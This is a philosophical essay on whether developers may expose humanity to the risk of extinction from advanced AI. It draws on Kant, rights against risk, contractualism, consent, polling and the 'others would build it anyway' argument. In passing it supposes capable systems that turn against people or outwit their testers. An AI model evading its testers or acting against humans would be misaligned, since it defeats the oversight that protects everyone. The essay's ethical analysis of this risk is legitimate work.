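Jecker and colleagues suspect a conflict of interest when technology executives lead the ethical debate, because their companies profit from AI. A company might exaggerate the danger to make its product sound powerful, or play it down to avoid regulation, so it is hard to know whether its estimates are too high or too low.

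Another common complaint is that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find no evidence for some critics' claim that this talk caused the boom in AI investment. They think it more likely that the success of ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry about extinction. Even if the talk does distract people from other problems, the risk of extinction could still be large.

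A more relevant argument is that we will get warnings. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect smaller disasters to lead governments to act before AI can kill a tenth of humanity. People made aircraft and reactors safer by learning from accidents in this way. Bostrom argued in 2002 that we can't deal with existential risks by trial and error, because we can't learn from a disaster that kills everyone. But we might still learn from smaller disasters, so the experts' expectation is reasonable if dangerous systems first cause damage we can survive, and if governments then react faster than companies develop AI.

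### Harms short of extinction

A developer who adds up expected benefits must also subtract harms that would leave most people alive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an event by 2050 in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of predictions) gave 70 percent, and members of the public gave 35 percent.

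AI could also help a few people take power from everyone else. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are authoritarian today, and the experts expect about the same number in 2040 when they aren't told to assume a particular pace of AI progress. If progress is rapid, they see a roughly 25 percent chance that at least two of the other eight will also be authoritarian by then, partly because AI makes surveillance and censorship easier.

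*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if companies and governments carry on as they are. Even with practical safety measures, the chance stayed above 10 percent for several, including the centralization of power, and inequality and unemployment. However, the experts counted either more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic. A loss of $100 billion is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year, so we can't treat these probabilities as estimates of the chance of extinction.

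People can also recover more easily from losing work than from losing political power. A government can compensate translators who lose their jobs to AI or help them find other work, but if a small group uses AI to make its rule permanent, there may be nobody left with the power to undo the harm. That would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would have permanently lost most of its prospects.

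Suppose we think a permanent tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. A system with a 4 percent chance of causing extinction and a 6 percent chance of causing such a tyranny is then as bad as one with a 7 percent chance of causing extinction alone. Its developer can't remove the risk of tyranny just by making the system obedient, because an obedient system, though less likely to take power for itself, may be more useful to people who want power.

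### Deciding by best guess

If nobody knows the probability of extinction, a developer could use her best guess. Bostrom argued in 2002 that we have no alternative. Refusing to estimate doesn't avoid the problem. Suppose a system would save 8 million lives. If we count only the roughly 8 billion people now alive, it is worth launching only if the risk of extinction is below 0.1 percent. A government that allows the launch and says the risk is unknowable is acting as if it were below 0.1 percent.

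A rough estimate of the risk may be enough to decide whether to launch a system. If Aaronson's friends disagree about whether the risk is 0.1 percent or 50 percent, a system that would save 8 million lives isn't worth launching on either view, since it only breaks even at 0.1 percent. But a system that would save 800 million lives breaks even at 10 percent, so whether it is worth launching depends on which friend is right.

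Best guesses are less reliable when the person guessing has a stake in the answer. A founder who wants to launch can sincerely estimate the risk at 1 percent while a critic with the same evidence estimates it at 20 percent, and neither can prove the other wrong. This is a reason to involve experts with no stake in the project, as Kent recommended for physics experiments.

### Deciding by precaution

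According to the precautionary principle, when an action threatens serious or irreversible harm, a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for putting off precautions. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) applies this principle to AI that matches humans across all kinds of tasks. He interprets the principle as assigning the burden of proof rather than forbidding such AI, so the people who want to build it must show that the risks are manageable.

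Klotz has an unusual reason for thinking the threat is serious. Horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years without general intelligence, while humans have existed for about 300,000 and can already destroy themselves. He infers that even an AI with good goals might be dangerous, because intelligence lets us change the world faster than we can predict the results. One species is too small a sample to support much of a generalisation. But his principle requires only a credible threat, and the developers' own warnings probably provide one.

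The usual objection is that caution can be dangerous too. Aaronson gives the example of the activists who campaigned against nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, sure that they were protecting the world from meltdowns and radioactive waste. In his view, they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more coal, oil and gas instead, which contributed to climate change. Stopping AI development might likewise prevent the discovery of cures, or leave humanity exposed to a pandemic that AI could have stopped.

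His example shows that we have to count the deaths that occur during a delay, but their number is limited. The 170,000 people who die each day add up to 62 million a year. Even if a system would prevent all of these deaths from the day of its launch, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, counting only people now alive. If the risk is 10 percent and a year of research removes a tenth of it, the risk falls by 1 point, which is enough. If the risk is only 1 percent, the same research lowers it by 0.1 points, which is too little. But if we also count Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people, any reduction of more than about six in a billion is enough.

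We still have to estimate probabilities when we apply the precautionary principle, because we need at least a rough idea of the danger to know whether waiting is the cautious choice.

### Making developers prove that their systems are safe

Häggström wants developers to demonstrate convincingly that a system's risk is small before they deploy it. Many countries already put this burden of proof on drug companies, which have to show regulators that a new medicine is safe enough before they can sell it. It seems fair to ask the same of AI developers, because they choose to create the risk, hope to profit from it, and know more about their systems than anyone else.

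In 2002, Bostrom warned that fixed ideas about where the burden of proof lies "can easily become unreasonably simplistic". In 2009, Aaronson said that human-level AI might be thousands of years away for all he knew. He now thinks he was wrong to demand proof only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who expected things to stay much the same. Someone who assumes that AI is safe until critics prove otherwise makes the same mistake, and so does a regulator who demands proof of safety without considering the harm delay could do.

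A harder problem is that the proof may be impossible. If Häggström is right about the limits of testing, no developer can meet his standard by running tests, so a rule that demands proof is currently close to a ban. Aaronson complains that this happened to nuclear power, where if a reactor was cheap enough to compete, people took that as proof that it wasn't safe enough.

Häggström might accept that result, since he thinks the current risk is far too high. Others could ask for less than proof. A regulator could state in advance the largest total risk it will accept and what kinds of evidence count, and demand stronger evidence for more powerful systems. A company with a narrow medical model might then need only ordinary tests. A company training a system that could outwit its testers would have to wait until it had some reason besides test results to think the system safe, such as an understanding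 of how it forms its goals. Meanwhile, the regulator would have to keep checking whether the delay was still doing more good than harm.

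## Exposing people to risk without their consent

A regulator who sets a limit on the risk from AI accepts that risk on behalf of everyone else, including people who may not want to run it. Häggström's taxi driver at least asks his passengers before he tries to jump the bridge. If they refuse and he jumps anyway, he wrongs them, even if he means well and the gamble really would be good for them. Many philosophers think that the people an AI developer endangers have a similar claim against her. If so, she needs more than good intentions and a favourable balance of benefits and risks to justify endangering them.

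### Using people and endangering them

In his humanity formula, Kant says we must use humanity, in ourselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". He uses "humanity" to mean the capacity to act on rational principles and choose one's own ends. He allows some uses of other people. If you hire a mason, you use him to get a house and he uses you to get money, and neither of you does wrong.

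Philosophers disagree about when we use someone merely as a means. Derek Parfit thought that, for Kant, this depends on whether the person could rationally consent. On this reading, pushing the fat man in front of the trolley might be acceptable, since he could rationally agree to die so that five others live. Similarly, a developer whose launch raised everyone's life expectancy could claim that she didn't have to ask for their consent, because everyone could rationally give it.

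Kleingeld argues in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that Kant required actual consent. Kant never says that we may steal from people who could rationally agree to part with their money, and when he discusses loans and servants, he insists that the lender and the servant must agree. On her account, I use you merely as a means if I use you for my ends and don't, as a matter of moral principle, make this conditional on your genuine consent to being used in that way. Your consent isn't genuine if I have deceived you or haven't told you what I want you for.

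Kleingeld argues that a person can be used merely as a means even if he consents. In her example, a dictator performs dangerous medical experiments on people from an ethnic group she is wiping out. One of them consents because he believes the results will help so many others. The dictator would have used him anyway, so on Kleingeld's account she uses him merely as a means, as she does the rest. By the same reasoning, a company that experiments on people without asking can't defend itself by finding out later that they would have said yes.

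It is less clear that a developer uses the people she endangers. Kleingeld thinks this depends on the agent's own reasoning. If a woman at a dark music festival sits on a man in a drunken coma, thinking he is a bag, she doesn't use him in Kant's sense, because she believes she is only using a bag. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* describes an account on which a pilot who bombs enemy soldiers doesn't use the bystanders he expects to harm. A developer who wants to cure diseases is in a similar position, because her plan would work just as well if everyone her system might kill were out of its reach.

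She does use some people. If she releases a barely tested model to see what goes wrong, she uses the customers who try it. She may also use the people whose writing she trains it on, although the encyclopedia leaves open whether using information about your social media activity counts as using you. But her plan doesn't involve using most of the people who would die in a catastrophe.

The humanity formula still protects them, because it also requires us to treat people as ends. Kleingeld (2024), in *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means*, discusses a mine whose chemical runoff poisons a neighbour's well. An owner who deliberately dumps chemicals on the neighbour's land to save money uses her merely as a means. A second owner, who poisons the well because he doesn't care where the runoff goes, doesn't use her, but he still violates the formula by failing to treat her as an end. A developer who is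 indifferent to the danger she creates is like the second owner.

Many developers worry about the risk and spend money on reducing it. But Kant also says that rational beings must be the "limiting condition" of the ends we choose to pursue. A developer who would carry on whatever the rest of us said isn't letting us limit her plans very much. She seems to owe us at least the truth about the danger and a real chance to object.

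This doesn't amount to a ban on risking people's lives. It also doesn't fully explain why gambling with everyone's life is worse than hiding a minor risk, which the universal law test failed to explain. The man who hides the risk uses his customers merely as means, which Kant absolutely prohibits, while the woman who gambles may not be using anyone. A better explanation of what is so bad about the gamble may start from what the people at risk are entitled to.

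### A right against risk

Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, begins with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping man. The gun doesn't fire and the man never finds out, so he suffers no injury or fear. Yet it seems clear that the player violated his rights, and that a bystander would have been justified in using force to stop it. So perhaps we have a right that others not expose us to risk, as well as a right that they not harm us.

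Almost everything we do exposes someone to risk. When you make toast, there is a chance, perhaps one in billions, that you will start a fire that kills your neighbour. Driving to work puts other people at far greater risk. If everyone had a right not to be exposed to any risk, and it were never permissible to infringe a right, almost nothing we do would be permissible. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

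Smith gives two reasons to doubt that we have a right only against risks above some threshold, such as one in 500,000. One of these reasons is a case in which the player picks at random from 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, only one of which has a bullet in it. The risk is one in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but it would still be wrong for the player to point the gun at anyone.

The other reason comes from a case by the philosopher David McCarthy. A man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in a pond, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of harming the neighbour who shares the pond. If he dumps it in a river, it has a one-in-a-million chance of harming each of a million people downstream. The threshold protects only the neighbour, so it favours the river, although dumping the chemical there has about a 63 percent chance of harming at least one person.

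These cases matter to a developer who thinks her system has only a tiny chance of killing each of us, but they don't help one who thinks the chance is 5 percent. A risk that high is like a round of Russian roulette with a twenty-chamber revolver, and any sensible threshold would rule it out unless something could justify infringing the right.

Robert Nozick tried to explain why we may run trains but not play even low-risk Russian roulette on strangers. According to Smith, he thought the difference was that the game has no value for society and isn't a normal or important part of people's lives. Smith replies that making toast would be no worse if hardly anyone owned a toaster, and that a tradition of playing roulette on strangers wouldn't make it acceptable. Smith's objection seems right about normality, but the value of an activity must matter somehow, or we couldn't explain why an ambulance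 may drive faster than a teenager showing off.

In an early essay, Thomson suggested looking at intentions instead, which is surprising given what she later wrote about the bomber pilot. The roulette player intends to expose his victim to risk, whereas someone making toast doesn't. McCarthy developed this idea, holding that every risk we impose infringes a right, but that we may infringe it if we have good enough reasons. Smith objects that a right can't be worth much if wanting toast is a good enough reason to infringe it.

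Smith also imagines a man with a broken toaster who agrees to play low-risk roulette on his neighbour in exchange for a slice of toast. He only wants the toast and has no wish to endanger anyone, but this hardly makes his behaviour any better. So it is a weak defence for a developer to say only that she doesn't want to endanger people. She also needs to be pursuing something important enough to justify the danger.

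Smith's own proposal distinguishes the probability of a harm from how abnormal things would have to be for it to happen. When a gun fires in Russian roulette, it has worked as it should, but a toaster that burns down the house next door has probably malfunctioned. This distinction may count against AI developers. If nobody knows how to give a very capable system the goals we want, the system could turn against us without any unusual malfunction, which would make the catastrophe more like the gunshot than the fire.

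The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that each of us has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that others may override it if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to our advantage. Drivers endanger each other but all gain from having roads, whereas the roulette player's victim gains nothing from the game.

This answer is the most useful one for AI because it makes us ask who gains. In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, Hansson (2018) proposes first listing who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. With advanced AI, everyone is exposed, a few people decide, and those few may become extremely rich. A farmer in a poor country who will never be able to afford medicines developed with AI is exposed without benefiting. To satisfy Hansson, a developer would have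 to show that her project is fair to that farmer, not just that people gain on average.

Another proposal is that we may impose risks on people if we compensate them for those risks. In *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, Sune Holm argues that this has serious practical problems, as thresholds do. Compensation after extinction would be impossible, since nobody would be left to pay or receive it. Developers would have to compensate people in advance, for example by giving everyone a share of their profits now.

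### Each person's prospects or each person's loss

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that allows the project. They compare people's complaints one at a time instead of adding them up. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) illustrates this with a choice between saving Ann's life and preventing a mild headache in any number of other people. A utilitarian will let Ann die if that prevents enough headaches, but a contractualist will save her because no single person with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

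When we don't know who will suffer, we can measure people's complaints in two ways. We can judge by each person's prospects beforehand, so that a small chance of dying gives them only a small complaint, or by what people actually lose. The philosopher Johann Frick defends judging by prospects, and Rüger describes the vaccination cases Frick uses to support this view. In these cases, a virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

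| Vaccine | What happens to the children | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All survive, but each has one paralysed leg | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each has an independent 0.1% chance of dying, and the rest are unharmed | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | 1,000 children whose names we know die, and the rest are unharmed | Certain death | Death |

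Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. If we judge by final losses, we have to choose vaccine 1, which paralyses a million children, because some child will almost certainly die under either of the others.

To support his choice, Frick considers one child at a time. Suppose life in full health is worth 10 to Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain, while vaccine 2 gives her an expected 9.99. If we cared only about Ann, we would choose vaccine 2, and the same is true of every other child. Whatever happens, we can then tell each family that we did what was best for their child. Scanlon originally judged by final losses but later changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

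Rüger finds this argument appealing but thinks contractualists should resist it. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of which is made of weaker glass. The villain will either shoot at the weak box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25. Their glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will disfigure the people inside and lower each person's wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. If we can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that we must spare her.

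Suppose the boxes are opaque, and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. Frick's view therefore implies that we should let the villain kill whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see how making the boxes opaque could make this right, since the person in the weak box will still lose her life to save others from much smaller injuries.

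People treat victims differently when they know who the victims are. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) gives the example of trapped miners. Societies will spend far more to rescue them than to prevent the same number of deaths among people nobody can name. Extinction is an odd case because we know who would die, namely everyone, but not whether it will happen.

Suppose an AI project gives everyone a 5 percent risk of immediate death and a 95 percent chance of living 20 years longer. Someone with 40 years left could expect 0.95 × 60 = 57 years. If everyone's prospects improve like this, and no safer option would improve them more, a contractualist who shares Frick's view should allow the project. This resembles Bostrom's reasoning about life expectancy, but it considers each person separately.

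But suppose one woman will never get the treatment. She can expect only 0.95 × 40 = 38 years, two fewer than without the project. Stopping it would deprive each person who could get the treatment of 17 expected years. If we compare only the size of the complaints, hers is much weaker, and the project may go ahead. She could reasonably answer that she is only asking others not to endanger her, while they want a benefit they can get only by endangering her. This reply seems good, but it depends on something like a right against risk, as well as on her prospects.

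If we judge by final losses instead, the distribution of deaths matters. If each person's 5 percent risk were independent of everyone else's, the project would kill about 400 million people. Someone killed with 40 years left would lose those 40 years, whereas she would miss out on only 20 extra years if nobody built the system. So the project would be wrong on this view.

With advanced AI, everyone shares the 5 percent risk, so either everyone dies or, more likely, no one does. A contractualist who judges by final losses must decide how much weight to give a complaint that probably no one will ever have. If she gives it full weight, she has to forbid the project and anything else that might kill someone, including everyday activities like cooking. If she multiplies it by its probability, the complaint against the project shrinks to 5 percent of 40 years, or two years, while the complaint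 against stopping it is 95 percent of 20 years, or 19 years.

She would then allow a project with a 5 percent chance of killing everyone and forbid one that was sure to kill 5 percent of people. People who care about the survival of humanity will think the first project is worse, though you might agree with her because it will probably kill no one. Contractualists can't easily call the first project worse on those grounds, because they consider only individuals' own reasons for objecting, not how good or bad the outcome is overall.

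### Informed consent for eight billion people

All these ways of weighing complaints let someone else decide whether a risk to you is justified, whereas in medicine you decide for yourself. Häggström thinks that at first glance it seems immoral for Sam Altman to risk Häggström's life without his informed consent. But he also sees why a rule designed for patients is hard to apply to a technology that affects everyone. The closest comparison he finds is geoengineering, deliberately altering the planet's climate, which would also affect people who never agreed to it.

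If every person had a veto, one refusal would stop a project, and most of the technological progress that has made people richer could never have happened. But if we ignore some people's refusals, we no longer have informed consent. Häggström cites Hansson's point that informed consent has to leave individuals free to opt out.

Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent instead. He wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it, which he says we don't have at present. He would want this even if extinction were impossible, because successful AI could still upend every part of the labour market and transform society. In his reply to Bostrom, Häggström asks more specifically for consent from a solid majority of the world's population. He calls it "shockingly elitist" that Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper.

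This request is more practical than a veto for everyone, but it isn't obvious that a majority can consent on behalf of a minority. If two of the three passengers in the taxi wanted to jump the bridge, the third could fairly say that they have no right to vote on her life. We do let majorities impose some risks, for example by setting speed limits, but those who lose the vote can campaign to change the limit later, whereas nobody could reverse a decision that led to extinction.

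There is also no election in which most of the world could vote. If American voters approved of building superintelligence, they would be accepting the risk for themselves, but they couldn't consent for people in Kenya or Brazil. And many people live in countries without free elections. Until someone finds a better procedure, a developer who takes Häggström's demand seriously may have to wait for a broad international agreement, which would be at best an indirect form of consent.

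Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence with risky surgery doesn't account for consent, since a surgeon can't operate on a patient who understands the choice and refuses. Doctors do operate without asking when the patient is unconscious and will die before he can wake up. People can answer questions about AI, which weakens the argument that humanity is like that patient because it has no way to answer. In many of Bostrom's own models, people also do best by waiting for years, which leaves time to ask them.

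The deeper problem is that medicine lets patients choose separately, while a developer of superintelligence is like a surgeon who can operate only on a whole ward at once. She must either operate on patients who refused or deny surgery to those who agreed. Public health officials face a mild version of this problem when they add fluoride to drinking water without asking everyone's permission. But the risk from fluoride is small and people who object can buy bottled water, whereas nobody can opt out of a superintelligent system that kills everyone.

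Ordinary people can have good reasons for refusing a risk even if they lack the expertise to give informed consent. Hansson imagines that he has checked a revolver and concluded that it is empty. If someone then pointed it at his head and asked to pull the trigger, he would say no. He also points out that experts make mistakes, so it isn't irrational for people to allow for error when an expert tells them a risk is small.

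### What people say they would accept

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* also lists Prince Harry and Susan Rice, a former US national security official.

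The two conditions are independent. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio says that we must first work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people" (Fortune, 2025). Even if scientists did this, the public might not want a superintelligent system to replace most human work. People might also be enthusiastic about a system that scientists considered dangerous.

A survey is better evidence of what the public thinks than signatures on a statement, because only people who agree with a statement sign it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Participants read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI before answering.

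| What the poll asked about | Answer |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI | 64% said that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it |
| Expert-level AI | 40% said that development should stop until it is proven safe and controllable, and 17% said that nobody should ever develop it |
| Either technology | 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible" |
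| How to develop advanced AI | 73% wanted "slow, heavily regulated" development |

These results suggest that most Americans don't consent to the current race, but many of the 64 percent would presumably accept superhuman AI once someone had proved it safe. However, Transformer reports that 30 percent of Americans think nobody should ever develop it.

The institute that ran the poll also organised the Statement, so it had an interest in the answers. The wording may also have encouraged agreement, since disagreeing that a powerful technology should be "proven safe and controllable" first sounds reckless. Polls by other organisations, which the institute cites, found a more divided public. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University found that 44 percent of American adults expected AI to do more harm than good and 38 percent expected the opposite. In March, YouGov found that 37 percent were concerned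 that AI could end the human race, while 74 percent were concerned that it could concentrate power in technology companies. So people may object to advanced AI even if they don't expect it to kill them.

The pollsters did not ask people whether they would accept Bostrom's gamble. To learn what risk people would accept, a pollster would have to describe the possible benefits and ask about specific odds, such as a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 95 percent chance of 20 more healthy years. A dying person might accept those odds even if she wants AI "proven safe", and a supporter of rapid development might reject them. The polls also cover only Americans, about 4 percent of the world's population.

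Even a perfect poll wouldn't be consent. If 64 percent of patients say they would accept an operation, a surgeon still has to ask each patient before operating. But a poll can show that a developer is wrong to assume public support. The Future of Life Institute also asked who should determine the future of advanced AI. International scientific organisations came first, with national government agencies very close behind, while AI companies and their leaders were trusted much less. Many people therefore seem willing to let someone else decide for them, but not AI companies.

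### People who want it sooner

Someone with a fatal disease and one year to live has little to lose from a launch now. In the example of a 5 percent risk and 20 extra years, it would raise her life expectancy from one year to about 20. If the developers wait two years to make their system safer, she will probably die before the launch, so it would be cruel to tell her that the delay is for her own protection.

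Researchers at Stockholm University argue that the strength of a person's right against a risk depends on her attitude to risk, because that attitude reflects how much she values what the right protects. On this view, the dying woman's right is weak if she would eagerly take the gamble, and a cautious person's right may be very strong. This seems sensible, but the developers can't launch a system for her alone, and she can't give up her neighbour's claim to safety along with her own.

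She can still complain about what she will lose because of the delay, and contractualists have to take this seriously. Measured in expected years, her complaint is far stronger than the other woman's, since she stands to lose about 19 years, while the woman who will never get the treatment stands to lose only two. We already accept some risk to healthy people for the sake of the sick. For example, an ambulance driver may speed through a red light, although this slightly endangers pedestrians.

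But the extra risk to each pedestrian is tiny, and the pedestrians may need an ambulance themselves one day, so the practice fits Hansson's idea of a fair system. Nobody thinks the driver should be allowed to take a 5 percent chance of killing everyone in the city to reach one patient, or even a thousand. The dying woman has a much better claim to help that doesn't endanger other people. She could ask for early access to experimental drugs, which risk only her life, or for more money for narrow medical AI.

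### People who cannot consent

More than two billion people are children. In medicine, parents can consent for a young child, but they are supposed to choose what is good for him rather than what they want for themselves. If the child is dying, they can reasonably agree to a dangerous operation. Suppose instead that he is healthy and has 70 years ahead of him, and a doctor offers a treatment with a 5 percent chance of killing him this week and a 95 percent chance of adding 20 years to his life. The treatment would raise his expected remaining life from 70 years to 85.5. Most parents would still refuse, and many people would think it outrageous that the doctor offered it.

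These parents may be making a mistake about expected value, but we often expect people to be more careful with someone else's life than with their own. An adult may climb a dangerous mountain because she loves climbing, but it would be wrong for her to carry a baby up with her. If the same is true of AI, most adults could be willing to take a risk themselves and still be wrong to accept it for their children. People with severe dementia can't understand the choice either, and they need someone to be careful on their behalf.

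People who don't exist yet can't consent to what we build, but if humanity survives, they will have to live with it. If a small group used AI to make its rule permanent, people born a century later could fairly object that nobody asked them and that they can no longer do anything about it. We can still avoid choices that would leave future people unable to reject what we built.

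## Whether it matters that others would build it anyway

People who never agreed to a risk can ask a developer to stop creating it. Many developers would answer that stopping wouldn't make anyone safer, because another company would build the same kind of system, perhaps with less care. If this replaceability argument is sound, it is permissible for a careful company to build something it considers dangerous, and the company may even have a duty to do so.

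### How joining could lower the risk

Suppose several careless companies are building advanced AI, with a 20 percent risk of human extinction. A careful company is deciding whether to join them. It expects to develop better safeguards, and if its rivals copy them, the total risk will fall to 15 percent. That is still a terrible risk, but the company cannot eliminate it. With eight billion people alive, the five-point reduction means 400 million fewer expected deaths. A founder who stays out to avoid complicity would leave everyone in greater danger.

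But her company might also speed up the race. Investors may put more money into AI once another serious competitor appears, and rivals may cut their testing to stay ahead of it. Suppose these effects would raise the risk to 25 percent.

| What the careful company does | Risk of extinction | Change in expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 20% | None |
| Joins, and its rivals copy its safeguards | 15% | 400 million fewer |
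| Joins, and the race speeds up | 25% | 400 million more |

The founder's aims and safeguards are the same whenever she joins. Whether she makes things better or worse depends on how her rivals respond, which is much harder to test than her own system. If these are the only possibilities, she should join only if she thinks the race is less than 50 percent likely to speed up.

She may also have a better option. Suppose she and her colleagues could instead reduce the risk to 13 percent by studying the safety of existing models and campaigning for regulation. By the same reasoning, founding the company would then be wrong, even if it would be better than doing nothing.

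### Anthropic's case for taking part

Amodei's claim that Anthropic lowers the total risk depends on Anthropic's influence over other companies. In his September essay, Amodei argues that if companies like his refused to build AI, people would miss out on its benefits, or authoritarian governments would control it. But he also thinks it would be reckless to move too quickly. His middle way is a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety.

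In November, Amodei gave an example of how the race to the top works. When someone accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He said that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He added that the race to the top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

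He also admits that leading the industry gives a company more influence over its rivals but "also accelerates the field". So Anthropic probably has both effects in the table, and Amodei thinks its record shows that the good one is larger. His recruiting story is some evidence that rivals copy good practices, but it doesn't show how much faster they build because they have to compete with Anthropic.

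In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that when Anthropic races towards superintelligence, it leads others to race too. He doesn't think the benefits justify this, because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. He also cites Amodei's remark that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could keep some of its influence while doing less to speed up the field.

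The industry's history gives another reason for doubt. As Häggström tells it, DeepMind's founders wanted to create superintelligence to benefit humanity. OpenAI's founders had a similar ideal but distrusted DeepMind, and later the founders of Anthropic and then xAI distrusted OpenAI. Each group could have argued that the world would be safer with a more trustworthy company in the race, and now four companies are racing. We can't know whether the risk would be lower if some of them had stayed out. But a founder who finds the argument convincing should consider that it may also have convinced the people she distrusts.

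### Glover's bandits

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". People who say this may mean that their contribution is too small to matter, or that someone else would do the same if they refused.

Glover's best-known example is about small contributions. A hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each with a bowl of a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one villager's bowl, and so obviously harms someone. The next week, the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Every bandit goes home believing he has harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers are as hungry as they were the week before.

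Glover concluded that when harm comes in degrees, each person who contributes to it is responsible for a fraction of it, even if the fraction is too small to notice. He didn't apply this to cases such as elections, where a vote makes no difference unless the total reaches a threshold.

Suppose 2,000 researchers at large AI companies together add two percentage points to the risk of human extinction, and each contributes equally. Each then adds a one in 100,000 chance of extinction, which amounts to 80,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. A leading company can hardly claim that its own contribution is too small to matter, so it has to argue that someone else would do the same.

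Glover took that claim more seriously. If another bandit is waiting to take my share of the beans, the villagers lose just as many whether or not I take part. We then have to look for less obvious effects, such as whether my joining in makes others more willing to do the same. For cases where there are none, Glover considered a principle from the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that lies may come into the world, and even rule it, but not through me. Someone who lives by this principle refuses to take part even when refusing changes nothing. Glover doubted that we should follow it when others would be worse off as a result.

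### George, the chemist

Bernard Williams had defended an attitude closer to Solzhenitsyn's two years earlier, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against*. He imagines George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work. George's wife has to support the family, and their young children are suffering from the strain. An older colleague can get him a well-paid job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if George refuses, the job will go to a chemist who has no such scruples and will probably push the research forward with more enthusiasm.

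A utilitarian will tell George to take the job, because his family needs the money and the weapons will progress more slowly if he does. Williams thinks this ignores that George would be the one making them. He believes each of us is specially responsible for what we do, as opposed to what we fail to stop others from doing. George has built his life partly around his opposition to these weapons, and Williams thinks it is absurd to expect him to drop this commitment whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce the best overall outcome.

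Williams thinks outcomes matter. In his example of the traveller who can save nineteen villagers by shooting a twentieth, he thinks the traveller should probably shoot. But he denies that this is obvious, though a utilitarian would have to say it is.

An engineer who can't bring herself to work on a system that might kill everyone can use Williams's argument to defend her refusal, even if a more eager engineer will take her place. The argument is less useful to a company, because a company doesn't have a life built around its commitments, although its founders do.

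Another important difference is that George would help by being slow and unenthusiastic, whereas a careful AI company can't do good simply by doing the job badly. It won't have much influence over its rivals unless its systems are nearly as powerful as theirs.

### What each does and what all do together

Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), argued that it is a mistake to judge an act only by its own effects. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies, so this way of judging implies that neither did anything wrong, even though together they murdered him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone.

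If two AI companies build equally dangerous systems, and either system alone would put the world in as much danger as both, each company can truthfully say that it adds nothing to the risk. Parfit can reply that together they create all of it, so both may be acting wrongly. His answer applies less clearly when the second company would start building only if the first stopped, because then only the first endangers anyone, even though the second is willing to.

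His principle doesn't clearly condemn a company that lowers the risk from 20 percent to 15. Given what the others are doing, people are safer because it joined. But the companies could lower the risk much further by all stopping, or by all slowing down until they understand their systems. So the careful company should also ask what it could do to make this happen, especially if it regrets the race while profiting from it.

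### One employee's choice

An employee can more easily say that someone would replace her. Suppose one of the 2,000 researchers resigns and her replacement is 95 percent as productive. Her resignation removes only a twentieth of her contribution to the risk, so it prevents 4,000 expected deaths instead of 80,000. These figures are invented, but they show that being replaceable can make a person's effect much smaller without making it negligible. Parfit also warned against ignoring tiny chances when an act might affect very many people.

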